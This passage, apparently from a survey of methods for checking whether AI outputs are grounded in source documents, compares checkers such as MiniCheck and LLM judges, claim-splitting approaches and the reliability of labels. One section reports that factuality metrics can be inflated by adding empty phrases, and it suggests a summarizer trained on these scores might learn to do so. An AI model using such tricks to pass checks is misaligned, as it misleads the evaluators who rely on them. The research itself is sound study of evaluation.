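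To test their checkers, Tang and colleagues combined ten existing collections into LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of about 13,000 test items. The average source length ranges from 100 to about 1,800 words across collections. The share of unsupported claims ranges from 10% for summaries of CNN articles to 77% for REVEAL, whose claims are steps in a model's reasoning. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the ten collections, first with the same default cutoff for all of them and then with a cutoff tuned for each. The last column gives the cost of running the whole test.

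| Checker | Default cutoff (%) | Tuned cutoff (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model from the TRUE project | 61.0 | 62.9 | 7.39 |
| SummaC, trained version | 62.1 | 71.3 | 0.85 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 69.4 | 1.87 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 67.9 | 70.4 | 0.85 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 | 0.20 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7 | 75.1 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus, prompted | 74.1 | – | 165 |
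| GPT-4, prompted | 75.3 | – | 107 |

MiniCheck was almost as accurate as GPT-4 at less than one four-hundredth of the cost. Its lead over the older checkers depends on the cutoff. The trained version of SummaC is 12.6 points behind with the default cutoff but only 3.8 points behind with tuned cutoffs. Much of MiniCheck's advantage is therefore that it works on new material without tuning, which helps anyone who has no labelled examples.

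The NLI model from the TRUE project did worst on average but scored 87% on REVEAL, close to the best result. REVEAL's sources are Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100 words, similar to the passages that AutoAIS usually checks. The model scored only 55% on the CNN summaries, whose sources are more than five times as long. A good result for AutoAIS on paragraphs therefore doesn't show that it is accurate on longer documents.

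Label balance also determines how useful the flags are. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on the CNN summaries was about 70%. If it accepts 70% of supported summaries and flags 70% of unsupported ones, then among 1,000 summaries with 100 unsupported, it would flag 70 unsupported summaries and 270 supported ones, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. On REVEAL, where most claims are unsupported and its accuracy was 86%, the same calculation shows that about 95% of the flags would be correct. Checking the outputs of a good summarizer is much closer to the CNN case.

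MiniCheck can in principle combine the three runtimes if they are in one document. When there are several documents, it checks the claim against each one separately and accepts it if any one of them supports it. A claim that needs a runtime from each of three documents would fail unless someone joined the documents first.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

An LLM can judge support from a prompt, without special training. It can read the whole source at once if the source fits within its input limit, write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and judge several sentences together. When Tang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for verdicts on a whole dialogue summary at once, accuracy hardly changed and the cost fell from $16.70 to $6.72.

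The prompt also defines what counts as support, so changing it can greatly change the results, as it did for GPT-5.4 in the study by Valjakka and colleagues.

In 2026, Yin and colleagues compared small checkers with GPT-4.1 on 14 collections, including the ten in the original LLM-AggreFact. Their own checker, ContextCheck, has 8 billion parameters and reads the preceding sentences of the output along with the one it is checking. The average balanced accuracies were:

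- GPT-4.1: 77.4%
- ContextCheck, with written reasoning: 76.5%
- ContextCheck, verdict only: 76.2%
- a later 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck: 75.4%

This small lead for GPT-4.1 is uncertain. The published results give it the same pair of scores, to two decimal places, on two unrelated collections, which looks like a copying error, and the duplicated score is included in the average. If GPT-4.1's true score on the second collection, RAGTruth, were as low as the weakest small checker's, ContextCheck would be slightly ahead. GPT-4.1 also dates from 2025 and is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the comparison can't show how well a current frontier judge would do.

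On the ten collections that the two studies share, GPT-4.1 averages 77.8%, only 2.5 points above GPT-4's result in 2024. Every checker in both studies scored about 60% or less on one of these collections, ExpertQA, which has answers to questions written by specialists. The labels may be part of the reason such different models all stop at the same level, and relabelling can change how checkers rank.

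The averages also hide large differences between kinds of claim. On CoverBench, where claims often require calculations or reading tables, the newer MiniCheck scored 62% and GPT-4.1 scored 77%. ContextCheck scored 66% when it gave only a verdict and 71% when it wrote out its reasoning first. A judge that reasons in writing is therefore the most likely of these checkers to tell 558 from 568. On Hover, whose claims require linking several pieces of evidence, every checker scored between 50% and 56%, and GPT-4.1 was near chance at 52%.

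ContextCheck did best on sentences that can't be understood without the ones before them. On one collection of such sentences, taken from broadcast interviews, its verdict-only version had a balanced accuracy of 92%, compared with 84% for the best rival small checker and 93% for GPT-4.1. But the labels came from four language models that all had to agree, and GPT-4.1 was one of them, so its score partly reflects agreement with itself.

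### Scoring long answers with several judges

Using several judges can reduce the influence of any one model's biases. FACTS Grounding (Jacovi et al., 2025), a leaderboard from Google researchers, uses several judges to evaluate long answers. Each task gives the model a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the model has to answer from the document alone. The judges were originally Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each from a different company.

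The judges first disqualify answers that do not properly address the request, because a model could otherwise score well by making one safe statement. They then decide whether the document supports the whole answer, so the conjunctive rule applies. The final score is the average of the three judges' acceptance rates, so a model with rates of 80%, 74% and 71% would score 75%.

Averaging cancels out errors only when the judges make different ones. If all three share a weakness, such as accepting a plausible detail that the document lacks, the average will reflect it too. The score also measures a model's performance over many answers, so it is little help in judging whether a particular answer is grounded.

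### What else changes the scores

A metric's scores can agree with human labels on average and still depend partly on something other than support. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six metrics for this problem, including QuestEval, the trained version of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini. Most of the sources were short, such as news articles and dialogues.

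They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confidently right about it and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics did worse on the hard summaries. This suggests that the metrics rely on surface features too, but the size of the drop is difficult to interpret because summaries with wrong human labels would also tend to end up in the hard group, and even a perfect checker would appear to fail on them.

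In a more direct experiment, they took summaries with known errors, each paired with a version that a person had minimally corrected, and had GPT-4 reword the summaries without changing the meaning. A good metric should score the corrected version higher and the reworded version about the same. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections. MiniCheck's score often fell when a rewording added negatives. For example, one summary said a student "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day, and the reworded version said the student "did not realize" it was not on that day.

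For most metrics, leaving the error in place and adding a random sentence from the source raised the score at least as much as correcting the error. For metrics that average over sentences, this follows from the formula. In the SummaC example above, adding a copied sentence with a score of 1.00 raises the result from 0.67 to 0.75, even though the unsupported sentence remains.

Adding text that carries no information also raised scores. AlignScore's score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76 when Ramprasad and Wallace added a sentence asserting that the summary was consistent with the document. MiniCheck's score for a claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when they added the fragment "The document discusses." They chose these examples for their large effects, and 0.49 is still just below MiniCheck's usual cutoff of 0.5. On average, such additions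 raised the scores of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a similar trained metric by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error.

Ordinary training doesn't reward a summarizer for adding such phrases, but a summarizer trained to maximise the score might learn to add them. Developers do use entailment scores as training rewards, and also to choose between possible continuations while a model is writing. The second use creates another difficulty, because the checker has to judge unfinished sentences. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) tested MiniCheck on partial sentences from model-written summaries and measured an F1 of only 33% for detecting unsupported text. A 1-billion-parameter model that they trained on partial sentences reached 48%.

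GPT-4o-mini was the most robust metric in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests. It consistently scored corrected summaries higher, and empty phrases hardly affected its scores. However, it sometimes relied on facts learned in training instead of the source. To measure this, Ramprasad and Wallace used Wikipedia facts and altered documents that contradict them. When the document was accurate, GPT-4o-mini scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the document was false and the unsupported summary was true, the rate rose to 3.1%.

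Ramprasad and Wallace write that GPT models "often" fall back on their own knowledge, though "often" is a strong word for a 3% rate. The gap between the scores for supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed, so a judge with a fixed cutoff could make more mistakes than you would expect from that rate. The risk is greatest when the source is wrong, fictional or newer than the model's training. For example, a judge relying on its own knowledge may reject a faithful summary of Germain's page because no hot dog championship took place in South Dakota.

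## What unit should be checked, and how should the verdicts be combined?

A checker can give one verdict on a whole output, or judge each sentence, each claim within a sentence, or only the words a reader picks out. Checking a large unit can miss errors. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that when an NLI model judges a three-part statement in one pass, strong support for two parts can outweigh a contradiction in the third.

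Sentences often have the same problem. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that the average ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Under the conjunctive rule, the right verdict on a mixed sentence is "no", but the reader can't tell from that verdict which part is unsupported.

### Splitting and rewriting

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia. A language model broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. People corrected the list, and other people marked whether Wikipedia supported each fact. The score for an answer y is

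f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

A system's score is the average over the requests it answered. ChatGPT scored 58%, which is a poor guide to how current models perform, but the method is still widely used. It also works for grounding if the source is the set of documents the model was given.

Splitting often produces claims that depend on context, such as "He was a director", so most methods then rewrite each claim to stand alone. This second step is called decontextualisation, and the rewritten claim is like an explicature in AIS.

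It's also unclear where splitting should stop. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This splits naturally into one claim per state, but a determined splitter could go on to "California exists". Their own method, Claimify, doesn't aim for the smallest possible claims. It uses a language model to take each sentence through three stages:

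1. Selection removes whatever nobody could verify, such as opinions.
2. Disambiguation looks for wording with more than one reading. If the question and the surrounding text settle the meaning, the model clarifies the sentence. If they don't, it sets the whole sentence aside.
3. Decomposition splits the sentence into claims and puts any added context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

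On 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the original text, according to an LLM judge that the researchers had checked by hand. The claims covered 87.6% of the verifiable information, so about one piece in eight never reached the checker. A rival method covered 92.2%, but only 89% of its claims followed from the text. Any error in the missing part goes unnoticed however good the checker is, and so does any error in a sentence set aside as ambiguous. (VeriTrail, a system for tracing claims through multi-step agents, also uses Claimify.)

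### When the source supports every piece but not the whole

Suppose a council's minutes record that it closed a bridge in March for a cycle race, and that inspectors found cracks in the bridge while it was closed. A model summarises this as "The council closed the bridge in March because inspectors had found cracks in it." The result depends on how the splitter handles "because":

| Claim | Do the minutes support it? |
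|---|---|
| The council closed the bridge in March. | Yes |
| Inspectors found cracks in the bridge. | Yes |
| The council closed the bridge because inspectors had found cracks. | No |

If a splitter produces only the first two claims, the summary gets a perfect score, because the error is in the link between them, which neither claim contains.

*The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) measured how large this kind of loss can be. Small open models broke claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looked for evidence on each. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test collection, accuracy was lower than when the model judged the claim directly. The largest drop was 27.6 points, from 88.7% to 61.1%. Adding a step that compared the evidence with the full claim recovered about half of the lost accuracy across those ten combinations. The rigid template and small models probably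 made these losses larger than usual, but with any method of splitting claims, it makes sense to use the pieces to find evidence and then judge the original sentence as well.

Splitting a claim into subclaims is most useful when each subclaim has its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by about 6 points on one collection when the evidence was matched to each subclaim, but made almost no difference when all subclaims shared the same evidence. On another collection, adding subclaims without their own evidence lowered F1 by nearly 7 points. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that the benefit also varies with the length of the input and the strength of the verifier.

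Some splitting methods also make a checker far too lenient. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that, with one such method, a checker recognised 94% of supported claims in a collection but only 8% of unsupported ones, a balanced accuracy of 51%. One possible cause is that the pieces had become too easy to support. *ElementCheck* (2026) first has a language model rate each sentence's complexity to judge whether splitting would help.

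### How much context to put back

Rewriting a claim can restore context that splitting removed, but it can also add too much. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of the claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. If the output was about the Swedish footballer of that name, a page about a different Ann Jansson might seem to confirm it. The claim therefore has to specify "the Swedish footballer". But if it also gives her date of birth and her club, a page that confirms the medal but omits her date of birth no longer supports the whole claim. Gunjal and Durrett recommend adding just enough to identify the subject, and choosing details that as many documents as possible would confirm. They call the result a molecular fact.

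One test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. An automatic checker reached the right verdict using the right person's page for 68.7% of atomic claims and 74.7% of molecular claims, which add just enough context to identify the person. A simpler prompt that added context more freely did slightly better, at 76.2%, but over half of a small sample of its rewrites contained unnecessary detail. The checker correctly rejected only 39% of the unsupported claims in molecular form, up from 22% in atomic form.

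Unnecessary detail can make a correct claim fail. In one case, "The album was released in 2018" was rewritten as a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. If the source gives the date but doesn't call the album a compilation, the checker will reject the claim even though the date is correct. Gunjal and Durrett estimated that two existing rewriting prompts caused this problem in 1.7% and 9.6% of claims. Even these low rates matter because a single biography contains dozens of claims.

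These choices can change a score more than a better model would. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) scored the same biographies against Wikipedia with the same checker, and the average rose from 33.0% for bare claims to 46.0% for rewritten ones. In a matched comparison, rewriting changed 19% of the verdicts, mostly from unsupported to supported, and about half of those changes involved replacing a pronoun with a name.

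In their own method, DnDScore, the checker receives both versions of a claim and judges only the short one, using the longer one as context. This helped with the claim "He began his wrestling career", which referred to Fuerza Guerrera. The rewriter had added another wrestler's name as an alias, so the checker rejected the rewritten claim, but it accepted the short one when it had both. Higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate. The highest under DnDScore, 61.5%, came from rewriting before splitting, which Wanner and colleagues warn can count the same background facts repeatedly.

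A checker can also keep a claim together but mark its parts separately. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If this is checked as a single claim and only the year is wrong, it scores zero. TriQua treats the population figure as the core fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker sees all three together but marks each one, so a wrong year gives a score of 2/3. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 8.2 points on average, compared with 9.0 for a method that keeps qualifiers inside the claim. The improvement is small, so the main benefit is that a reader can see which part failed.

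### Letting the reader choose the words

A reader may care about only one detail in a long answer. In *LAQuer*, Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) designed localised attribution queries for this situation. In their example, a reader of an answer about genetically modified food highlights "They deserve to know what they are eating". The system first rewrites the statement to make clear that "they" means consumers, then finds the source passages that support it.

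For summaries of several documents, this reduced the text to read from about 1,700 words to 32, not counting common words such as "the". But AutoAIS classified only 49.7% of the rewritten claims as supported by the selected passages, compared with 84.5% for the full documents. When the researchers checked a small sample themselves, the drop was larger, from 91.5% to 39.0%. The system often left out passages needed for context. For a summary of Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings, it found the issues under discussion but not the text establishing that the hearings were for the Supreme Court.

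A failed query is therefore weak evidence that a claim is ungrounded, and the reader may still have to search the documents. Anything the reader doesn't highlight stays unchecked. Hirsch and colleagues also simulated the highlights by having GPT-4o split the outputs into facts, so the experiment doesn't show which words real readers would choose.

### Thirty claims and one verdict

A system that checks every claim still needs a rule for combining the verdicts into an overall judgment. *CLATTER* (2025) applies the conjunctive rule to the parts of a single claim, and its judge prompt states that rule, under which a claim is supported only if all its parts are. *CREDENCE* describes a similar rule in one passage but a majority vote in another. A majority vote would accept a statement with two supported parts and one contradicted part, which is the error that splitting the statement was supposed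 to prevent.

The conjunctive rule also magnifies the checker's own mistakes. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a share f of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent. A fully grounded report with n claims then passes with probability

P(pass) = (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 5% and n = 30, the pass rate for perfectly grounded reports is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so nearly four out of five would fail. Reducing f to 1% raises the pass rate to 74%, and reaching 90% would require an f of about 0.35%. If the checker's mistakes cluster in certain reports, more of the others will pass.

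Thirty claims is not many, since the biographies that Min and colleagues studied averaged 26 to 41 facts in 110 to 155 words. At 300 claims, a fully grounded report would pass about once in five million attempts. Splitting a report into finer claims also makes it less likely to pass, because the checker has more claims to get wrong.

Knowing that a report failed also gives the reader very little information. Suppose half of all 30-claim reports are fully grounded and the others contain one unsupported claim each, which the checker catches 70% of the time. The checker would reject 79% of the grounded reports and 93% of the others, so only 54% of rejected reports would contain an unsupported claim. The individual flags are more useful. In a report with one unsupported claim, about one in three flagged claims would be unsupported, compared with one in thirty claims overall.

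Averaging avoids this problem, but the score doesn't reflect how serious an error is. A report with 29 supported claims out of 30 scores 97% whether the remaining claim is a wrong middle name or an invented criminal conviction. Trivial claims can also raise the average. A splitter used by Wanner and colleagues turned one sentence about the actor Liam Neeson into claims that included "'Schindler's List' is a film" and a statement that the mid-1990s were the years around 1995. When they filtered out repeated and uninformative claims, the average hardly changed for bare claims but fell by almost 4 points for claims that had been rewritten before splitting. A list of the flagged claims is more useful to a reader than a pass-or-fail verdict or a percentage.

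### A score that rewards saying little

Neither rule penalises omissions, so an answer with one safe, supported claim gets a perfect result under both. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of FActScore. The score also excludes requests that a model declines, and ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests in their study.

Splitting an answer into claims can even distract a judge from what is missing. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges a reference answer and asked whether a candidate answer was fully supported, with omissions counting against it. When the judges split the candidate into claims, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of incomplete answers and Gemini Flash Lite 12.5%. When they split the reference instead and checked whether the candidate covered each part, they recognised 87% and 74.5%. The comparison favours splitting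 the reference, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by removing half of the reference content, and the prompt for splitting the candidate didn't mention completeness. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, splitting the candidate did better than judging it as a whole.

Measuring coverage requires a list of what the output should contain. For open-ended text, some metrics set a target number of facts, but Liu and colleagues point out that the choice of number is subjective. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, used Formula 1 racing because timing data make it possible to list the relevant facts by rule. For a question about tyre strategy, these include the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the tyre changes and the finishing position. The benchmark has 7,253 such questions about 157 races, in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and Santillana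 compared models on a sample of 207.

Precision here is the share of a model's claims that the data support, and recall, or coverage, is the share of the listed facts that it states correctly. Their harmonic mean is the combined score. The Portuguese results were:

| Model | Precision | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
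| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

In the most extreme case, the model with the highest precision came last on the combined score, and the one with the lowest precision came first. In English, grok-4.3 rose only from second on precision to first on the combined score, but DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from last to third. A content filter had blocked about a third of the English questions for both models.

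Santillana repeated the test with weather forecasts, using 150 records in each language. Again, the most precise model did not have the highest combined score in any language, but the effect was weaker, perhaps because a weather record has fewer facts to leave out.

When the models were told to state every relevant fact, average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and grok-4.3's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Such a large drop is odd after a request for more detail, and it may be partly a scoring fault. Santillana reports that failed calls to the claim extractor were at one point counted as zeros, which briefly reversed a ranking until a rescoring corrected it.

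Even this list is complete only for the types of fact it includes. One model named a driver and described a swing in the title race, neither of which was in its data, and still got a perfect precision score because the extractor didn't cover those types of claim.

Most document collections come with no such list, but a rough substitute may be available. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a small model wrote research briefs on the topics of 63 real papers, and each paper's own reference list served as the list of sources to cite. With the longest excerpts, the cited sources supported 58% of the model's cited claims, both when it was given the listed papers and when it had to use whatever its search found. But coverage, which is that rate multiplied by the share of listed papers cited, was 0.33 when the model was given the papers and 0.22 when it searched. A reference list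 is only one reasonable selection, though, so a brief that cites other good papers would also lose credit.

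## How far can the labels that grade these checkers be trusted?

Without a gold mapping, researchers can only rank checkers by how often they agree with human labels, so mistakes in the labels can distort the ranking. If annotators mislabel seven of 100 claims, a checker that judges all 100 correctly scores 93%, while one that makes the same seven mistakes scores 100%.

Annotators can agree on a wrong label. The AIS annotators, for example, agreed fairly well with one another but were more lenient than the experts. Researchers who re-examined existing labels have found some too strict and others too lenient.

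### Re-examining 14 collections

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, gathered examples from 14 datasets: 11 from a later version of LLM-AggreFact, plus SciFact, Hover and CoverBench. They removed about 42% of the examples by having a language model discard claims that nobody could check in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". After they dropped near-copies of the source and balanced the labels, 1,749 examples remained.

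Each item took about four minutes to inspect, so they used models to choose which ones people would read:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every item and wrote out their reasoning. At least one of them disagreed with the human label on 40% of the items.
2. Three LLM judges assessed whether the reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. Only 344 items passed all three.
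3. Two of the paper's authors read each of the 344 and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

If both readers accepted the reasoning and saw nothing debatable, they counted the original label as wrong. This happened for 117 items, or 6.7% of the whole set. Another 159 items (9.1%) were ambiguous, and the model was wrong on the other 68. The readers' first answers matched on only 52.4% of items, so the team reviewed many of the disagreements again.

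Seo and colleagues made a cleaned test set, ClearFacts, by correcting the wrong labels and moving the ambiguous items to a second set, GrayFacts. Most corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". Among the CNN summaries, unsupported items fell from 47 to 21.

Seo and colleagues point out that the combined 16% is not an error rate for the original collections, because they filtered and rebalanced the items first. Nobody inspected the other 1,405 items by hand, so some wrong labels probably remain.

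### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items by the main reason that readers might disagree. The remaining 2.5% fit none of these categories.

| Kind | Share of ambiguous items | What the verdict depends on in one example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Whether the photographer whom the document calls "Richardson" is Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | Whether "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" is an apology |
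| Knowledge | 20.1% | Whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club |
| Numerical | 10.1% | Whether 197.9 pounds supports "around 198 pounds" |

Few readers would reject the last one. The others are harder to judge, and a yes-or-no label for them mostly reflects how strict the annotator was. A checker can lose points on such items just by being stricter or more lenient than the annotator.

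Annotators don't always notice the ambiguity. Ding and colleagues re-examined FaithBench and found a summary that mentioned the 2014 Booker Prize shortlist. The source said only that the prize was in its 46th year, so working out the date takes outside knowledge. Every annotator had still marked the sentence as consistent.

### Why MiniCheck fell from second to fifth

Seo and colleagues scored nine checkers before and after the cleaning. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported items. These were the top five before cleaning:

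| Checker | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 70.8 | 82.9 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.7 | 81.7 | 11.1 |

MiniCheck went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind, and dropped from second place to fifth. These are models from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current judges, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the labels.

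It's less clear that the new order is right. Scores on GrayFacts are far below chance, which Seo and colleagues suggest is because the collections have different conventions for ambiguous cases. The selection method is probably a bigger reason. An item could enter GrayFacts only if a leading model's verdict differed from its label and came with a good argument, so similar models were bound to do badly on it. Removing those items, and changing other labels to match a model's verdict, would raise the scores of similar models the most. MiniCheck gained 7.8 points from the cleaning, while the other four in the table gained between 10.0 and 12.7.

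Seo and colleagues left the four selecting models out of the ranking to avoid this bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them. The annotators also read the model's reasoning before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help, though not to trust it fully. Both practices could have made them more likely to agree with a model.

No person would have seen the errors that all four models shared with the original annotators. Evidence from grammar tests suggests such errors could be common. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of language models flagged 1.7% of the items in one benchmark, while human judges had found 5.5% faulty.

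The labels of Ding and colleagues have a similar problem. GPT-5 was one of five models whose disagreements with the draft labels prompted the annotators to look again, so it had a chance to influence the labels that graded it. On these summaries, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% and MiniCheck only 60.8%, a much wider gap than on ClearFacts. The gap is so large that GPT-5's influence on the labels probably doesn't explain all of it.

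### Worked examples and claims that take several steps

Seo and colleagues tested 12 general-purpose models on ClearFacts and found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting) raised the scores of all but one. GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3, and o1 from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in the study. The choice of examples made little difference for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets.

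Some of the improvement on ClearFacts could come from a stricter definition of support rather than from the examples, because the instructions changed too. The prompt without examples told the model to accept anything that the document "strongly implied", while the prompt with examples told it to reject a statement if any information was missing. On the three most common kinds of ambiguous item, o1 accepted 81% to 87% of statements with the first prompt and 53% to 60% with the second.

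MiniCheck trails o1 most on complex claims. On the LLM-AggreFact items in ClearFacts, it scored 86.7, about 4 points behind o1 with examples. The gap was 11 points on Hover and 18.5 on CoverBench, the two collections whose claims need the most reasoning. Seo and colleagues then made 25,200 training examples by linking facts from different Wikipedia pages. Adding these to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter checker raised its overall score from 81.1 to 83.8, with the largest gains on Hover and CoverBench.

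Scores on the same collection can measure different things. MiniCheck scored 75.2 on Hover here before any cleaning, but every checker in the comparison by Yin and colleagues scored between 50% and 56%. The measures differ slightly, but not enough to explain a gap of about 20 points. The two teams probably selected the items or prepared the evidence differently.

### Errors that careful annotators miss

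Labels can also be too lenient. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three freelancers judge every sentence in 96 model-written summaries of short stories from Reddit. The freelancers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, and by their labels 63.5% of the summaries were faithful.

Subbiah and colleagues then tried two other methods. In the first, three of the researchers judged the summaries themselves and discussed every disagreement. In the second, GPT-4 flagged possible errors, and three new freelancers decided which were real. After the researchers merged all the results and removed false alarms, only 37.5% of the summaries were faithful. The original freelancers had missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful ones.

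In one story, the narrator invites a woman for Valentine's Day and says of her, "Her heart was mine". He then kills her and cuts out her heart to eat it. The summary described him as dreaming of finding love, and the freelancers accepted this. Annotators may miss fewer errors in ordinary documents such as news reports or minutes, which rely less on hidden meanings than stories do.

The choice of annotators made a large difference too. In a preliminary test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk accepted 97% of the summaries, freelancers from Upwork accepted 64%, and the researchers accepted 45%.

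Incomplete labels can make a checker look as good as an expert. When GPT-4 checked the summaries claim by claim, its balanced accuracy against the freelancers' labels was 67.1%, and the researchers' own verdicts scored 68.7%. Against the merged labels, GPT-4 scored 65.3% and the researchers scored 85.8%, partly because their verdicts had helped create those labels.

### Do annotators average?

*Averaging Bias* proposes a reason for lenient labels. Annotators who give one verdict on a whole summary may accept it if most of it is right, although the strict conjunctive rule requires every sentence to be supported. Suppose a summary has two supported sentences, scored 1 each, and one unsupported sentence, scored 0. The strict rule takes the minimum, which is 0, while the mean is 0.67. If annotators often call such summaries faithful, their labels should track the mean more closely than the strict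 rule would predict.

To test this, the researchers had five small and medium-sized open models judge each sentence in four benchmarks. They then measured how strongly the minimum and the mean of each summary's verdicts correlated with the overall label. If the sentence verdicts were perfect and the annotators strict, the minimum would always equal the label, so its correlation would be 1. The mean's correlation would be slightly lower, at 0.95 if each summary had three sentences and each sentence had a 90% chance of being supported.

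Errors by the judge can reverse this order even if the annotators are strict. One false flag changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean score of three sentences by only a third. In the same example, if the judge gets 12% of sentences wrong, the paper's formulas give correlations of 0.53 for the minimum and 0.54 for the mean. So the test is valid only if the judge's error rate is below a threshold, which the researchers calculated for each benchmark.

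They estimated the error rates by labelling the sentences of 25 summaries per benchmark. They also reviewed sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries labelled faithful. The correlations below are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge overall.

| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean did better | Reviewed flags that were real errors |
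|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The review found clear mistakes in summaries labelled "faithful". One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, but the source said the team's manager was six games away from winning the title. The frequency of such mistakes varies a lot. All five judges flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-Other, but in only 2% of those in AggreFact-CNN.

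The evidence that annotators average sentence scores is weaker, especially on the two benchmarks where the mean did better for every judge. No annotator judged the HaluEval summaries. HaluEval treats the published summaries as faithful and uses ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions. In AggreFact-Other, most of the overall labels come from annotations of separate claims or marked errors, not from judgments of whole summaries. The reviewer also found 54% of the sampled sentences there too fragmentary or unclear to judge. For two of the judges, the highest sentence score matched the labels better than the mean did, although no sensible annotator would accept a text because one sentence is supported.

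On the other two benchmarks, the differences are mostly small compared with their margins of error. The check on the judges is also weaker than it appears. On AggreFact-CNN, the five judges' estimated error rates run from 12% to 16%, below the 17.5% threshold, but all five 95% confidence intervals extend above it. The paper's main text puts the intervals below the threshold, but its detailed results contradict this.

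A follow-up on single sentences avoids some of these problems because people had labelled those sentences directly. The researchers split about 10,000 sentences into smaller claims. For all five judges on both collections, the mean of the claim scores matched the human label better than the lowest score did. The researchers then reviewed 20 sentences that people had accepted but where all five judges had flagged a claim. Only nine contained a real error. One of these said that a resolution had passed unanimously, while its source said only that "the ayes have it". In the study by Seo and colleagues, o3-mini made almost the same mistake when it took "motion carries" to mean a unanimous vote. If the label contains this error too, a checker that makes it is scored as correct.

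Annotators could also produce this pattern without averaging. Suppose they apply the strict rule but notice each error only half the time. They would reject 50% of summaries with one error and 88% of those with three, so their labels would also follow the share of supported sentences. The correlation test can't distinguish this from averaging, and the missed errors in the Reddit stories make this explanation quite plausible. Reminding annotators of the rule would help only if they were averaging. If they were missing errors, they would need more time or help finding them.

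### What a score can support, and what better labels would need

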